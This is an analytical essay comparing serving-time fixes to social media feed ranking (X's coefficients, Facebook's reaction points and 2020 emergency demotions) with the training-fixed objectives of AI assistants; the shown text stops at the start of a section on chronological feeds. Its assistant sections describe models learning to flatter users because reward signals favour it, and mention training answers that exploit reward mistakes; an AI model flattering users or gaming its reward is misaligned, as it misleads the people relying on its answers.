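# Serving-time ranking fixes and objectives fixed in trained model weights

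## Where a feed and an assistant keep their objectives

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows when a user opens its app. Early feeds put the newest post first. Most large platforms now predict how the user would react to each available post and put the posts with the best predicted reactions at the top. An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. It also works by prediction, since its neural network builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text.

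Either kind of system can favour something its operator did not want. A feed may promote posts that start quarrels, and an assistant may flatter its users. How the operator can fix this depends on where the system keeps its objective, meaning whatever in its design makes it choose one post or answer over another. A feed keeps much of its objective in a short list of numbers that engineers can edit while the service runs. An assistant's objective shaped it during training, and what remains of that objective is spread across the model weights, the billions of numbers that training sets inside the network.

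Serving time is when a trained system answers a request. Eight cases, three from feeds and five from assistants, bear on whether an operator can repair a feed at serving time but not an assistant. The difference in design seems to imply this, but several of the cases count against the claim in its strong form.

### From predicted reactions to a ranked feed

Twitter, now X, gave outsiders their first good view of a large working feed in March 2023, when it published much of the code behind its For You timeline. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the sequence. Each time a user opened the timeline, the service gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A small statistical model thinned the pool. A larger neural network, the "heavy ranker", then took in several thousand facts about the user, the author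 and the post, and estimated for each remaining candidate the probability that this user would reply, retweet, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or give negative feedback. Last came the scoring formula, which multiplies each probability by a coefficient and adds up the products:

score = Σ (coefficient × predicted probability of the reaction)

The posts with the highest scores went to the top. Li and Gao separate two jobs. The network forecasts the probabilities, which it learns to do from records of past behaviour, and the platform sets the coefficients by judging what each reaction is worth.

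Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noticed that the formula was missing from the published code. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), he explained that Twitter stored the formula separately because it needed frequent changes, so Twitter also had to publish it separately. Twitter had already revised the public file once by the time he wrote.

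That revision may be why sources give different figures. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, and Li and Gao use the same values. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equated a reply with 27 retweets, but under the revised weights a reply equals 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a third-party guide, gives a coefficient of −74 for predicted negative feedback. That figure is less well supported than the others, although it fits Narayanan's remark that negative feedback counted heavily.

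Suppose the service has two posts to rank for one user, one calm and one provocative, and only likes, replies and negative feedback count. The user is more likely to like the calm post, but more likely to reply to the provocative one and to give it negative feedback.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(negative) | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 0.023 |
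| Provocative post | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.277 | −0.098 |

With the 2023 coefficients, the calm post gets 0.050 for likes and 0.135 for replies, and loses 0.037 for negative feedback. The provocative post gets 0.020 and 0.405, and loses 0.148, so it ranks first because of replies. If an engineer cuts the reply coefficient to 1, the provocative post's score drops below zero and the calm post ranks first. The two posts tie when the coefficient is about 7. The new coefficient applies from the next request, without any retraining, and the network's six predictions stay the same.

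The effect of such an edit on a post's score is simple to calculate, but its effect on how many people see the post is much harder to know. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, because reach depends on repeated interaction between the ranking and users' responses to it. Only the company could measure the actual increase in audience, by running a controlled comparison.

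There may be no set of coefficients that fixes a given fault. Li and Gao tested this for one fault, the exposure that X gives to posts linking to unreliable news sites. They rebuilt the ranker in a simulation, using some 40 million posts from the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 sets of coefficients. About three quarters of the sets increased the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones. Their explanation is that unreliable posts draw more retweets and fewer replies than reliable posts with the same total engagement, and that in a sum a surplus of one reaction can always make up for a lack of another, whatever the coefficients. Changing the formula itself helped more. Li and Gao added a factor that shrinks the whole score when the network predicts few replies and quotations, and this lowered the low-credibility share of exposure by 5 to 8 per cent at the settings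 they favour.

The result comes from a simulation with a much simplified ranker and users who never adapt, so the percentages deserve little trust outside it. The structural point, that a ranker can be easy to edit without being easy to repair, holds up better. Changing the coefficients and adding the extra factor are both serving-time edits that need no retraining, but changing the coefficients worked less well. The best set of coefficients narrowed the gap in exposure about three quarters as much as the extra factor did, and only by ignoring every reaction except quotations, which would have made a very different feed. Sets that kept the order of posts close to the original narrowed the gap less than a quarter as much.

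### X's ranking code in 2026

X has since rebuilt this system. In January 2026 it published new code, and Social Media Today reported Elon Musk saying that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. If that were literally true, the feed would have lost the adjustable part of its objective and would already resemble an assistant.

In the notes to its code release of 15 May, X (2026) states that it "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that programmers chose and computed for the ranker, such as a score for the author's reputation. X replaced these features with a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 model. The transformer uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict fifteen reactions to each candidate post, from a like to a report. X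 designed it so that its predictions for a post do not depend on the other candidates.

Some hand-written rules also seem to be gone. The scoring steps in the May notes don't mention the multiplier for paying subscribers or the penalty for clicking "not interested". According to the third-party guide, one such click in the older system cut an author's scores to a fifth for that user, and the scores recovered gradually over 140 days. The notes are only a summary, however, so these omissions are weak evidence that the rules were removed. Other rules clearly remain. One lowers the scores of an author who appears repeatedly, another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and several filters remove posts that are old, already seen, from blocked accounts, or in breach of X's rules on spam and gore.

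The scoring formula also has the same form as in 2023. The transformer predicts reactions, then a separate component multiplies each prediction by a coefficient and adds the results. Musk's description therefore fits only the prediction part of the system. X still sets by hand the coefficients that determine how much each reaction counts.

Dataconomy reported that X left those numbers out of the January release for "security reasons". In August, according to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X published a much larger body of code that included the parameters for its signals. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, 5 for a reply, a quotation or a share by private message, 4 for a new follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The reply coefficient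 had therefore fallen from 13.5 to 5. When Li and Gao put X's new values for replies and quotations into their simulation, the order of posts barely moved and the exposure of unreliable posts did not measurably change.

X has apparently kept adjusting its coefficients. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, traced the coefficient for "not interested" from −43.2 in August through four changes to −55.72 around the end of November. Nobody seems to have checked his reading, but if it is right, the worked example shows how fine the control can be. With X's August values of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, and with "not interested" standing in for negative feedback, the provocative post leads by 0.084 to 0.078. Raising only the penalty, by a tenth to the −47.52 that Mick reports for late September, puts the calm post slightly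 ahead.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the decisions in X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found thirteen places where the running code depends on something X did not release. Elsewhere the code included a rule but not the value it ran with. For instance, the factor that downranks posts from accounts the viewer does not follow had a default of 0.75, which X could override from outside the code. An auditor could work out what such a rule did but not how strongly X applied it. The August 2026 release closes part of that gap, but, as Bekavac and Mayer observe, outsiders cannot verify that a platform runs the code it discloses.

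Their audit also suggests that the contrast between feeds and assistants is becoming less clear. X had started using Grok, its language model, for moderation, labelling posts and ranking, and the instructions and model weights behind those labels are not public. John Thickstun, a computer scientist quoted by Dataconomy, thinks decisions in such systems are moving into networks that even the company's own engineers do not understand. Bekavac and Mayer cite Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is also merging language models with its recommendation systems.

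If X's feed gives too much credit for replies, X can lower a coefficient. But if its transformer wrongly predicts what a group of users would enjoy, or Grok mislabels harmless posts as spam, changing a coefficient won't correct the model, so X can only dampen the effect or retrain. Dampening may still help a good deal. Mick describes a rule, which he could not confirm to be live, that gives posts no credit for predicted replies if Grok labels them as fishing for replies. The rule is hand-written but relies on a language model's judgement, and X could switch it off in a moment.

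### How training gives an assistant its dispositions

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a network processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each next piece from what came before. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no consistent way of responding when a person asks it something. Post-training teaches it one. OpenAI describes its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people and existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-rated ones more likely and answers like the low-rated ones less likely.

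OpenAI mentions signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Which signals are used, and how much each counts, shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI gives no formula for combining them. The simplest method is to multiply each signal by a coefficient and add the results to get the total reward. A feed's scoring formula uses the same arithmetic, with predicted reactions instead of ratings.

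The usual way to write the goal of this stage needs two models. Let q be a reference model, normally the one that came out of training on example answers, and p the model in training. For a prompt x and an answer y with total reward r(x,y), training looks for the p that makes the following as large as possible:

average of r(x,y) over the answers p gives − β × KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) over answers y drawn from p. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one drifts away. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, training would push the model towards whichever odd answers score highest, including answers that exploit mistakes in the reward.

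This problem has an exact solution:

p(y|x) = q(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this formula is optimal, let p′ be the right-hand side. The objective then equals β × log Z(x) − β × KL(p‖p′). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and is zero only if p equals p′, so p′ maximizes the objective. Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

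A modest difference in reward can dominate a model's behaviour if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is small enough. A prompt might have just two possible answers, one candid and one flattering, with the reference model giving the candid one 70 per cent of the time. The candid answer gets a reward of 1.0, and the flattering answer gets 1.5 because users tend to like it. With a β of 0.5, the formula raises the probability of the flattering answer from 30 per cent to about 54. With a β of 0.1, which weakens the penalty, it would reach 98 per cent.

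Suppose the developer now sees the mistake and lowers the reward for flattery to 0.5. A similar correction for the provocative post worked at the next request, but this one has no effect on the deployed model, which computes probabilities from its weights and the input text, without using r. Users still get flattery 54 per cent of the time. The figure falls to about 14 per cent only if the developer trains again from the reference model with the corrected reward.

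Real training departs from the formula because it stops after a limited number of steps, a network can only approximate the ideal distribution, and developers vary the objective. None of these differences puts the reward back into the deployed model. Under the formula, however, multiplying the deployed model's probabilities by exp(change in reward/β) and rescaling them would give the same 14 per cent without further training. This is trivial for two answers but hard for the practically endless set an assistant could give, and the methods that apply a reward at serving time are attempts to approximate it.

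Both designs use a weighted sum, and in both the company chooses what should count. X's servers compute the sum afresh for every user and every post. The assistant's developer computes it during training, and afterwards only its effects on the model's weights remain.

### What an operator can still do after training

The easiest substitute for a coefficient is the system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation to instruct the model. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can do the same with what OpenAI calls a developer prompt. These prompts work because an assistant's answer depends on all the text before it. The model computes p(y|s,x), the probability of an answer y given the system prompt s and the conversation so far x, so editing s changes the probabilities without changing the model weights. The new text takes effect as soon as the servers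 start to use it, and the operator can remove it just as fast.

An instruction in the prompt is a much less exact tool than a coefficient. An engineer at X can calculate how changing a coefficient from 13.5 to 5 affects a score, but an operator cannot calculate what "do not flatter the user" will do, because the result depends on how the model was trained to respond to instructions. The instruction may suppress flattery in ordinary conversations but fail in unusual ones, or it may make the model curt with people who only asked for encouragement. It also leaves the model's underlying disposition unchanged, so a product that uses the same model with a different prompt may still flatter users.

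An operator can remove the disposition by replacing the model's entire set of weights with an earlier one, but only if an earlier version without the disposition exists. This rollback needs no training, but on a large service it is slower than editing a prompt. In 2025, OpenAI took around 24 hours to fully roll back ChatGPT's main model because it wanted to keep the service stable. A rollback also brings back the old version's faults and loses the newer version's improvements. On a feed, the platform can restore a single old coefficient and leave the rest of the system up to date.

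Retraining is the remedy that addresses the cause. The developer changes the example answers or the reward signals, runs post-training again and checks the result. OpenAI's checks include automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a comparison on a small share of real users. In roughly the first year after GPT-4o reached ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. Retraining can also introduce faults, because many signals act on the same model weights and a new signal can weaken the effect of an old one. OpenAI believes this happened when it added users' thumbs-up ratings in April 2025.

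### The claim under test

Laid out as an argument, the view that feeds are repairable at serving time and assistants are not has four premises:

1. A platform can change what its feed promotes by editing numbers and rules that the system applies at every request.
2. The faults people find in feeds come from those numbers and rules, so that editing them removes the faults.
3. An assistant's dispositions lie in its model weights, and only training produces new model weights.
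4. Neither a new system prompt nor a return to an earlier version removes an unwanted disposition while leaving the rest of the assistant as it was.

From these it would follow that operators can repair feeds at serving time and cannot repair assistants at serving time.

It is largely clear from the designs that feed coefficients can be edited and that an assistant's reward cannot. Whether the edits fix anything is an empirical question, and Li and Gao's simulation gives some reason to doubt that they do for feeds. Of the four claims, the one about prompts and rollbacks is the easiest to refute, because a single clean repair by prompt would be a counterexample. Even then, the weaker claim that serving-time repairs tend to be more precise and more complete for feeds than for assistants could still be true.

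Writers on feeds and writers on assistants mostly work separately, and few have compared the two in these terms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came close in *Human Compatible* (2019), which uses feeds that maximise clicks as an early example of a machine with a badly chosen objective. He compares how the fault arises, and in that respect the two cases do look alike. Thickstun's remarks, which are only about X, weigh against any sharp contrast in how to fix the fault, because the more of a feed's ranking happens inside a neural network, the less of it can be changed by adjusting a coefficient. Li and Gao take the opposite view of X's design, at least for the last step, and chose to study the scoring formula because a platform can easily change it.

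We can compare cases as different as a Facebook demotion and a line in Grok's prompt by asking the same questions about each. How quickly did the fix take effect once the operator decided to act? An operator may take months to admit a fault and minutes to correct it, and we can learn about the design only from the time the correction took. How much of the fault did the fix remove? A measured effect on users is better evidence than a company's statement that the problem is solved or, for the reason Narayanan gave, a change in scores. What else changed, whether in other content, the assistant's usefulness or how long people stayed? Could the operator undo the fix, and did undoing it restore the earlier state?

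At a platform, the order to fix the ranking may come from an engineer with access to a configuration file, an executive who overrules the engineer, or a legislature. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks that their recommender systems create, and to offer users at least one way of ordering content that does not rely on profiling. With assistants, any business that builds on a model can rewrite its own developer prompt, but only whoever holds the model weights can retrain the model. For the most widely used assistants, that is the company that made them.

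## Facebook's reaction points and emergency demotions, 2017–2021

In 2017 Facebook's users commented on, liked and reshared posts less than before, and the company (renamed Meta in 2021) feared that they might eventually leave. It responded with a new scoring formula for its News Feed, designed to reward what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to US regulators and Congress. Reporters have used them to trace the formula's coefficient for the "angry" reaction from late 2017 until Facebook cut it to zero almost three years later. Those documents, and others obtained by a congressional committee, also cover the emergency rules that Facebook switched on for the 2020 election, mostly withdrew that December, and partly restored after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

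### How Facebook chose the points

Staff settled the values in little more than a month. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the CNN reporter Metz describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that explains how. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts each kind of feedback would prompt. The values therefore partly reflected how well a reaction kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the work looked limited, since the note mentions no survey about the content of the posts.

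A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love", "haha" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A comment, a message or a reshare with added text could earn 30 if Facebook counted it as significant, which required at least about five different words. Shorter comments probably earned 15, the figure CBS News gives for comments in general. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event, while *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, gives 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

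Leaving closeness aside, a family photo with 40 likes, 6 "love" reactions and 2 long comments would score 40 + 30 + 60 = 130 points. An accusation against a politician with 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 3 long comments would score 10 + 100 + 90 = 200, half of it from the "angry" reactions. A feed that predicted these responses would rank the accusation first.

At least one employee anticipated the problem and asked colleagues whether the fivefold coefficient would give the feed a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to a Washington Post report summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), a journalism site at Harvard. A colleague answered that it was possible. Facebook tested the formula at several strengths on a subset of users and launched it in January 2018.

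The new formula worked by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had traffic to lose, so his complaint alone is weak evidence. Facebook's researchers then checked, and found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They found the same pattern when they looked at 13 other publishers and sites. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party estimated its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and that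 the party blamed the new formula.

The parties' accounts are self-reports, and the parties had reasons to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. If the accounts are even roughly right, though, they suggest that changing a coefficient may not be a complete repair. Li and Gao's simulated users never adapt to a new ranking, whereas publishers and parties on Facebook adapted within months. Lowering the coefficient again would reorder the feed at once, but campaign teams that had learned to attack would keep attacking until they noticed that it no longer worked.

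### From five points to none

Facebook first cut the weight of the angry reaction in 2018, to four times that of a like. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* mentions the cut only for anger, and other accounts say the remaining reactions stayed at five times. But the writer of an internal note of 11 December 2019, quoted by Metz, remarked that all reactions still counted the same, so the cut most likely applied to every emoji.

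Facebook next set the angry reaction at 1.5 points, probably in early 2020 during one of its rounds of changes to the formula. On 31 July 2020, in their final proposal for the second half of the year, staff chose zero after discussing with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". An internal post of 15 September announced the change for about 1 October. The "love" reaction ended up at 2 points.

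With these last values and long comments still at 30, the family photo in the example would score 112 and the accusation 100, so the photo would rank higher. A fourth long comment would put the accusation ahead again. Comments always had the larger coefficient, and an argument under a post produces many of them.

According to Nieman Lab, Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the coefficient to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active. This is the best evidence in this case that editing one coefficient removed part of a fault, but it is weak. Nieman Lab does not say how large the three reductions were. Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments in the same round of changes, and it introduced the first election measures within days. A comparison with users who kept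 the old formula could separate the effects of these changes, but Nieman Lab does not mention one.

Some commentators thought the press had misdescribed the affair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline, which set five points for anger against one for a like, made it seem that Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new reactions earned five points. The Cato Institute attributed the bonus to emoji being a stronger sign of interest, since people pick them less often than the default like. It also noted that users chose "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts.

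The objection is right about motive, as nothing in the documents suggests that Facebook set out to promote anger, but it does less to excuse the result. A ranking compares posts with one another, so a rare reaction can matter a great deal if it is concentrated on one kind of post. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Giving "angry" the same points as "love" lifted those posts above others that drew only likes. But because angry reactions were rare, there is also reason to expect that removing their points changed only a small part of most people's feeds.

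The weight on angry reactions stayed wrong for almost three years, although engineers could change it in a day. Facebook knew how to retune the formula. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day, and by the end of September it was running a different mix, with more recommended video, in 11 countries. But misinformation was harder to measure than daily use, and staff disagreed in good faith about anger. Techdirt points out that some defended it as a core human emotion that can feed protest against autocrats. In 2019 Facebook tried to work around the weight by starting to demote posts that drew an unusual share of angry reactions.

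The larger obstacle was that Facebook used MSI both as the formula for ranking posts and as the goal for its product managers. A change that led people to argue less would lower MSI even if it made the feed better, so any fix would be judged by the faulty measure it was meant to correct. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, as it had already done for posts about politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch the change more widely "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". His decision concerned reshares, but the same condition would have applied to any proposal to count anger less. Counting anger less seems not to have caused the feared loss, and a trial in 2018 might have shown this.

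### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook had meanwhile prepared much bolder changes for the presidential election. Its civic integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, drew up 63 emergency measures, known as "break glass" measures. Nobody has published the full list. The fullest account is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a leaked draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. Jackson (2024), who helped write the draft, notes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that it describes and dates only 12 of the 63.

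An employee quoted in the committee's draft called one of these measures the most meaningful lever that Facebook had found against hate speech. In proportional demotion a classifier, meaning a program trained to recognise posts that break a particular rule, first estimates the probability p that a post does so. The system then cuts the post's score by that same percentage:

demoted score = score × (1 − p)

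Suppose a post with a score of 200 is at the top of a user's feed, and the classifier is 70 per cent confident that it is hate speech. Its score drops to 60. The next post has a score of 100 and a confidence of 10 per cent, so it drops only to 90 and moves to the top. A reader who looks for the first post can still find it.

Facebook needed something this gentle because its classifiers were poor. It required 95 per cent precision for automatic enforcement, so 95 of every 100 posts it acted on had to break the rule. The same employee estimated that, at that setting, it caught about 1 per cent of the hate speech on the platform. Catching even 10 per cent would have required letting precision fall below 25 per cent.

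If users had posted 100,000 pieces of hate speech, the strict setting would catch 1,000 of them and wrongly flag about 50 innocent posts. A setting with 25 per cent precision would catch 10,000 but wrongly flag 30,000. Deleting all 40,000 would be indefensible. If the classifier gave each of them a confidence of 25 per cent, proportional demotion would instead reduce every score by a quarter. Three innocent posts would still lose some of their audience for every hateful one, and the hateful one would keep three quarters of its score. Proportional demotion also does little to posts with very high scores. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

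Zuckerberg considered proportional demotion in April 2020 but limited its strength because it might reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI). He later allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies. Facebook introduced it for hate speech and graphic violence at 25 per cent strength on 20 October. It raised this to 100 per cent on 28 October and did the same for incitement the next day.

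Other measures depended on a post's source rather than its text. Facebook gave news publishers a "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) score for trustworthiness. From 7 November it demoted news from low-scoring publishers and boosted news from high-scoring ones. Zuckerberg had delayed this in October because he did not want to alter people's news sources just before the vote. According to Deccan Herald, traffic from Facebook rose for CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* and fell for the partisan sites Breitbart and Occupy Democrats. The demotions were well targeted, since low-scoring publishers produced as much as 70 per cent of the posts from Facebook pages that attacked the legitimacy of the election.

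The crudest rule demoted posts by keyword. From 5 November, Facebook applied it at 80 per cent strength to posts whose wording matched claims of voter fraud. Keyword matching alone cannot distinguish a post that spreads such a claim from one that rebuts it, but engineers can adapt it to a new rumour within hours. On 6 January they used it against the claim that the left-wing Antifa movement was behind the violence at the Capitol, and on 12 January against the claim that Donald Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act.

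For groups, Facebook mainly restricted its own recommendations. Its classifiers worked badly on groups less than two or three weeks old because they had too little data, and a group could reach millions of views in that time. From October, Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group younger than 21 days, and then any American group devoted to civic or political matters. The second rule clearly affected many harmless groups, but 14.6 per cent of the civic group recommendations Facebook had shown users were for groups it later took down for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 per cent for other groups.

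The committee's draft gives these dates for the 12 measures.

| Measure | First on, 2020 | Off or weaker | Back on, 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion | 20 October | 3 December | after 6 January | off 25 January |
| 50% demotion of posts at least 50% likely to be hate speech | 5 November | 9 December (threshold raised to 70%) | 6 January (50% again) | kept, modified 25 January |
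| Demotion by voter-fraud keywords | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new claims | off 30 January |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly shared debunked claims | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | off 29 January |
| Low-NEQ news demoted, high-NEQ news boosted | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | off 16 February |
| Low-NEQ pages left out of recommendations | 22 October | 10 December | after 6 January | off 16 February |
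| Brake on viral links to unknown websites | 9 October | 10 December | no restart listed | off |
| No boost for posts from groups unfit to recommend | 20 October | 7 December | after 6 January | off 5 April |
| Comment freeze in groups with many hateful comments | October | 1 December | after 6 January | off 29 January |
| Demotion of civic videos from low-NEQ news pages | 12 October | never | | stayed |
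| No recommendation of groups under 21 days old | 4 October | never | | stayed |
| No recommendation of civic groups | 20 October | never | | stayed |

Evidence on how well these measures worked is patchy. Removing the boost for posts from groups unfit to recommend cut views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4 per cent. According to the draft, demoting repeat sharers cut views of misinformation by perhaps 42 per cent, but there are two reasons for doubt in the internal note behind that figure. Its author dated the demotion to late September, more than a month before the launch on the committee's list, and added that misinformation stayed flat as a share of all views in groups. If views of misinformation fell that much while their share stayed flat, total views in groups must have fallen by about as much, and the demotion may have had little to do with the decline. Bagchi and colleagues,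 working from outside the company, later estimated that the emergency measures together cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent.

### Why Facebook switched them off

Within weeks of the vote, Facebook was withdrawing many of these measures. The committee's investigators count at least 34 of the 63 as rolled back after 8 December, the company's target date. *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts the number as high as 22, based on an internal spreadsheet. At a company meeting, staff asked whether the "nicer news feed" that came with the quality scores could stay, and were told that it had never been meant to last.

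Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president for integrity, defended the company in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He argued that Facebook had designed the measures for sudden spikes in activity that could overwhelm its normal enforcement. He wrote that it had turned some of them off "responsibly and gradually" as the warning signals returned to their earlier levels, and had left many in place until the inauguration. He held the people who broke the law and those who incited them responsible for the attack, and called it absurd to blame one item in a long list of protections. The lasting changes he cited included a phase-out, begun in late 2019, of the models that promoted political posts because people were likely to reshare them.

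In a television interview quoted by the Inquirer, Haugen accused the company of restoring its old settings as soon as the election was over "to prioritize growth over safety". Fortune (2021) reports that in the day after the attack, employees criticised Facebook internally for failing to act aggressively against "Stop the Steal", the movement built on the false claim that Trump had won. Chakrabarti later wrote that he had proposed a working group on posts that denied the election result, and that Rosen had refused because even studying the problem would create "momentum and expectation for action".

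The committee's evidence supports part of each account. Facebook's measures of incitement had returned to pre-election levels by the start of December, and the company withdrew several rules gradually. For instance, it reduced the boost and demotion by news quality to 75 per cent on 1 December, 50 on the 3rd, 25 on the 8th and zero on the 10th. But the committee also found that Facebook had switched off three measures too early by mistake, including the comment freeze. The company left them off because the lapse was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them was not "worth the risk". Facebook also discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep its protections until the Georgia runoff election on 5 January, and concluded that a state election did not qualify.

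Rosen's strongest point, which he did not make, is that the first Stop the Steal group grew despite proportional demotion, the ban on recommending new groups and a cap on invitations. It appeared on 4 November, when all three were in force, and gained more than 361,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. The cap slowed 400 of its members that day and 250 the next. Copies soon appeared, and Facebook acted against only 43 of the 321 Stop the Steal groups that it reviewed in November. It had no rule against denying an election result, so moderators could not act until a group had collected enough strikes for other offences. Organisers who send thousands of invitations do not depend on the ranking of the feed, so changing a ranking coefficient would not have stopped them. The committee's investigators concluded that weak and inconsistent moderation contributed more to the attack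 than recommendation algorithms did.

The December withdrawal may still have done harm. Demotions that reduced hate speech and false claims in November would presumably have reduced them in late December too if they had stayed in place, though the investigators concede that nobody can know how political talk on Facebook would have gone. Facebook also relied on weak evidence when it decided that the danger had passed, because its classifiers missed most incitement, especially in comments, and the company chose not to study election denial.

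### A fix that is easy to withdraw

Staff began to restore the measures on 6 January while police were still securing the Capitol. Keyword demotion and the stricter hate-speech threshold came back that day, and the news-quality ranking followed a week later. Facebook could restore the measures without having to develop them again because it had kept them as settings that it could turn up or down, whereas no developer of an AI assistant could retrain a model in an afternoon.

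The same settings made the fixes easy to abandon. If Facebook had built the news-quality score into its ranking permanently, someone would have had to justify a project to remove it. Instead, Facebook could turn each measure on or off by changing a number, and every group with a stake in growth or politics could press for the change. Facebook's public policy staff reviewed ranking changes for political risk and had the final say over the civic integrity team's work. Zuckerberg himself decided on the most powerful demotions. In early December the company broke up the civic integrity team and moved its staff to other departments.

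Facebook had limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250, and it lifted this cap on 16 December. In February 2021 the growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all restrictions on groups. An internal assessment found that the cap had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 per cent and the number of groups active each day by 1 to 2 per cent, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. According to the assessment, however, the cap did seem to slow fast-growing problem groups such as Stop the Steal. Facebook kept the cap for emergencies only, but around March it made both limits on recommending groups permanent.

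Switching a rule back on does not undo what happened on the platform while it was off. In September 2020 an employee warned that pausing recommendations would do nothing about harmful groups that were already large. Likewise, restoring a rule in January could slow the growth of later groups but could not reverse memberships gained in December.

Outsiders had little chance to object in time. Facebook confirmed within days that it had withdrawn the news-quality boost, but the dates of the other measures became public only through the leaked draft, long after the election. A user whose feed grew worse in December 2020 could not have known that Facebook had turned a setting down. Jackson complains that Meta alone decides when, and to whom, it discloses such measures.

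## Switching users to a chronological feed

A platform can also stop using its scoring formula and show people posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Some critics of ranked feeds have proposed this as a remedy for political polarization. A chronological feed needs only the time of each post and the user's list of followed accounts, not predictions or coefficients, so a platform can switch a user over at the next request and switch back just as quickly. Because the switch removes the whole ranking at once, it is also a good test of how much the ranking contributes to a feed's problems. Two large experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram and one on X, have measured how the switch affects users.

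### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

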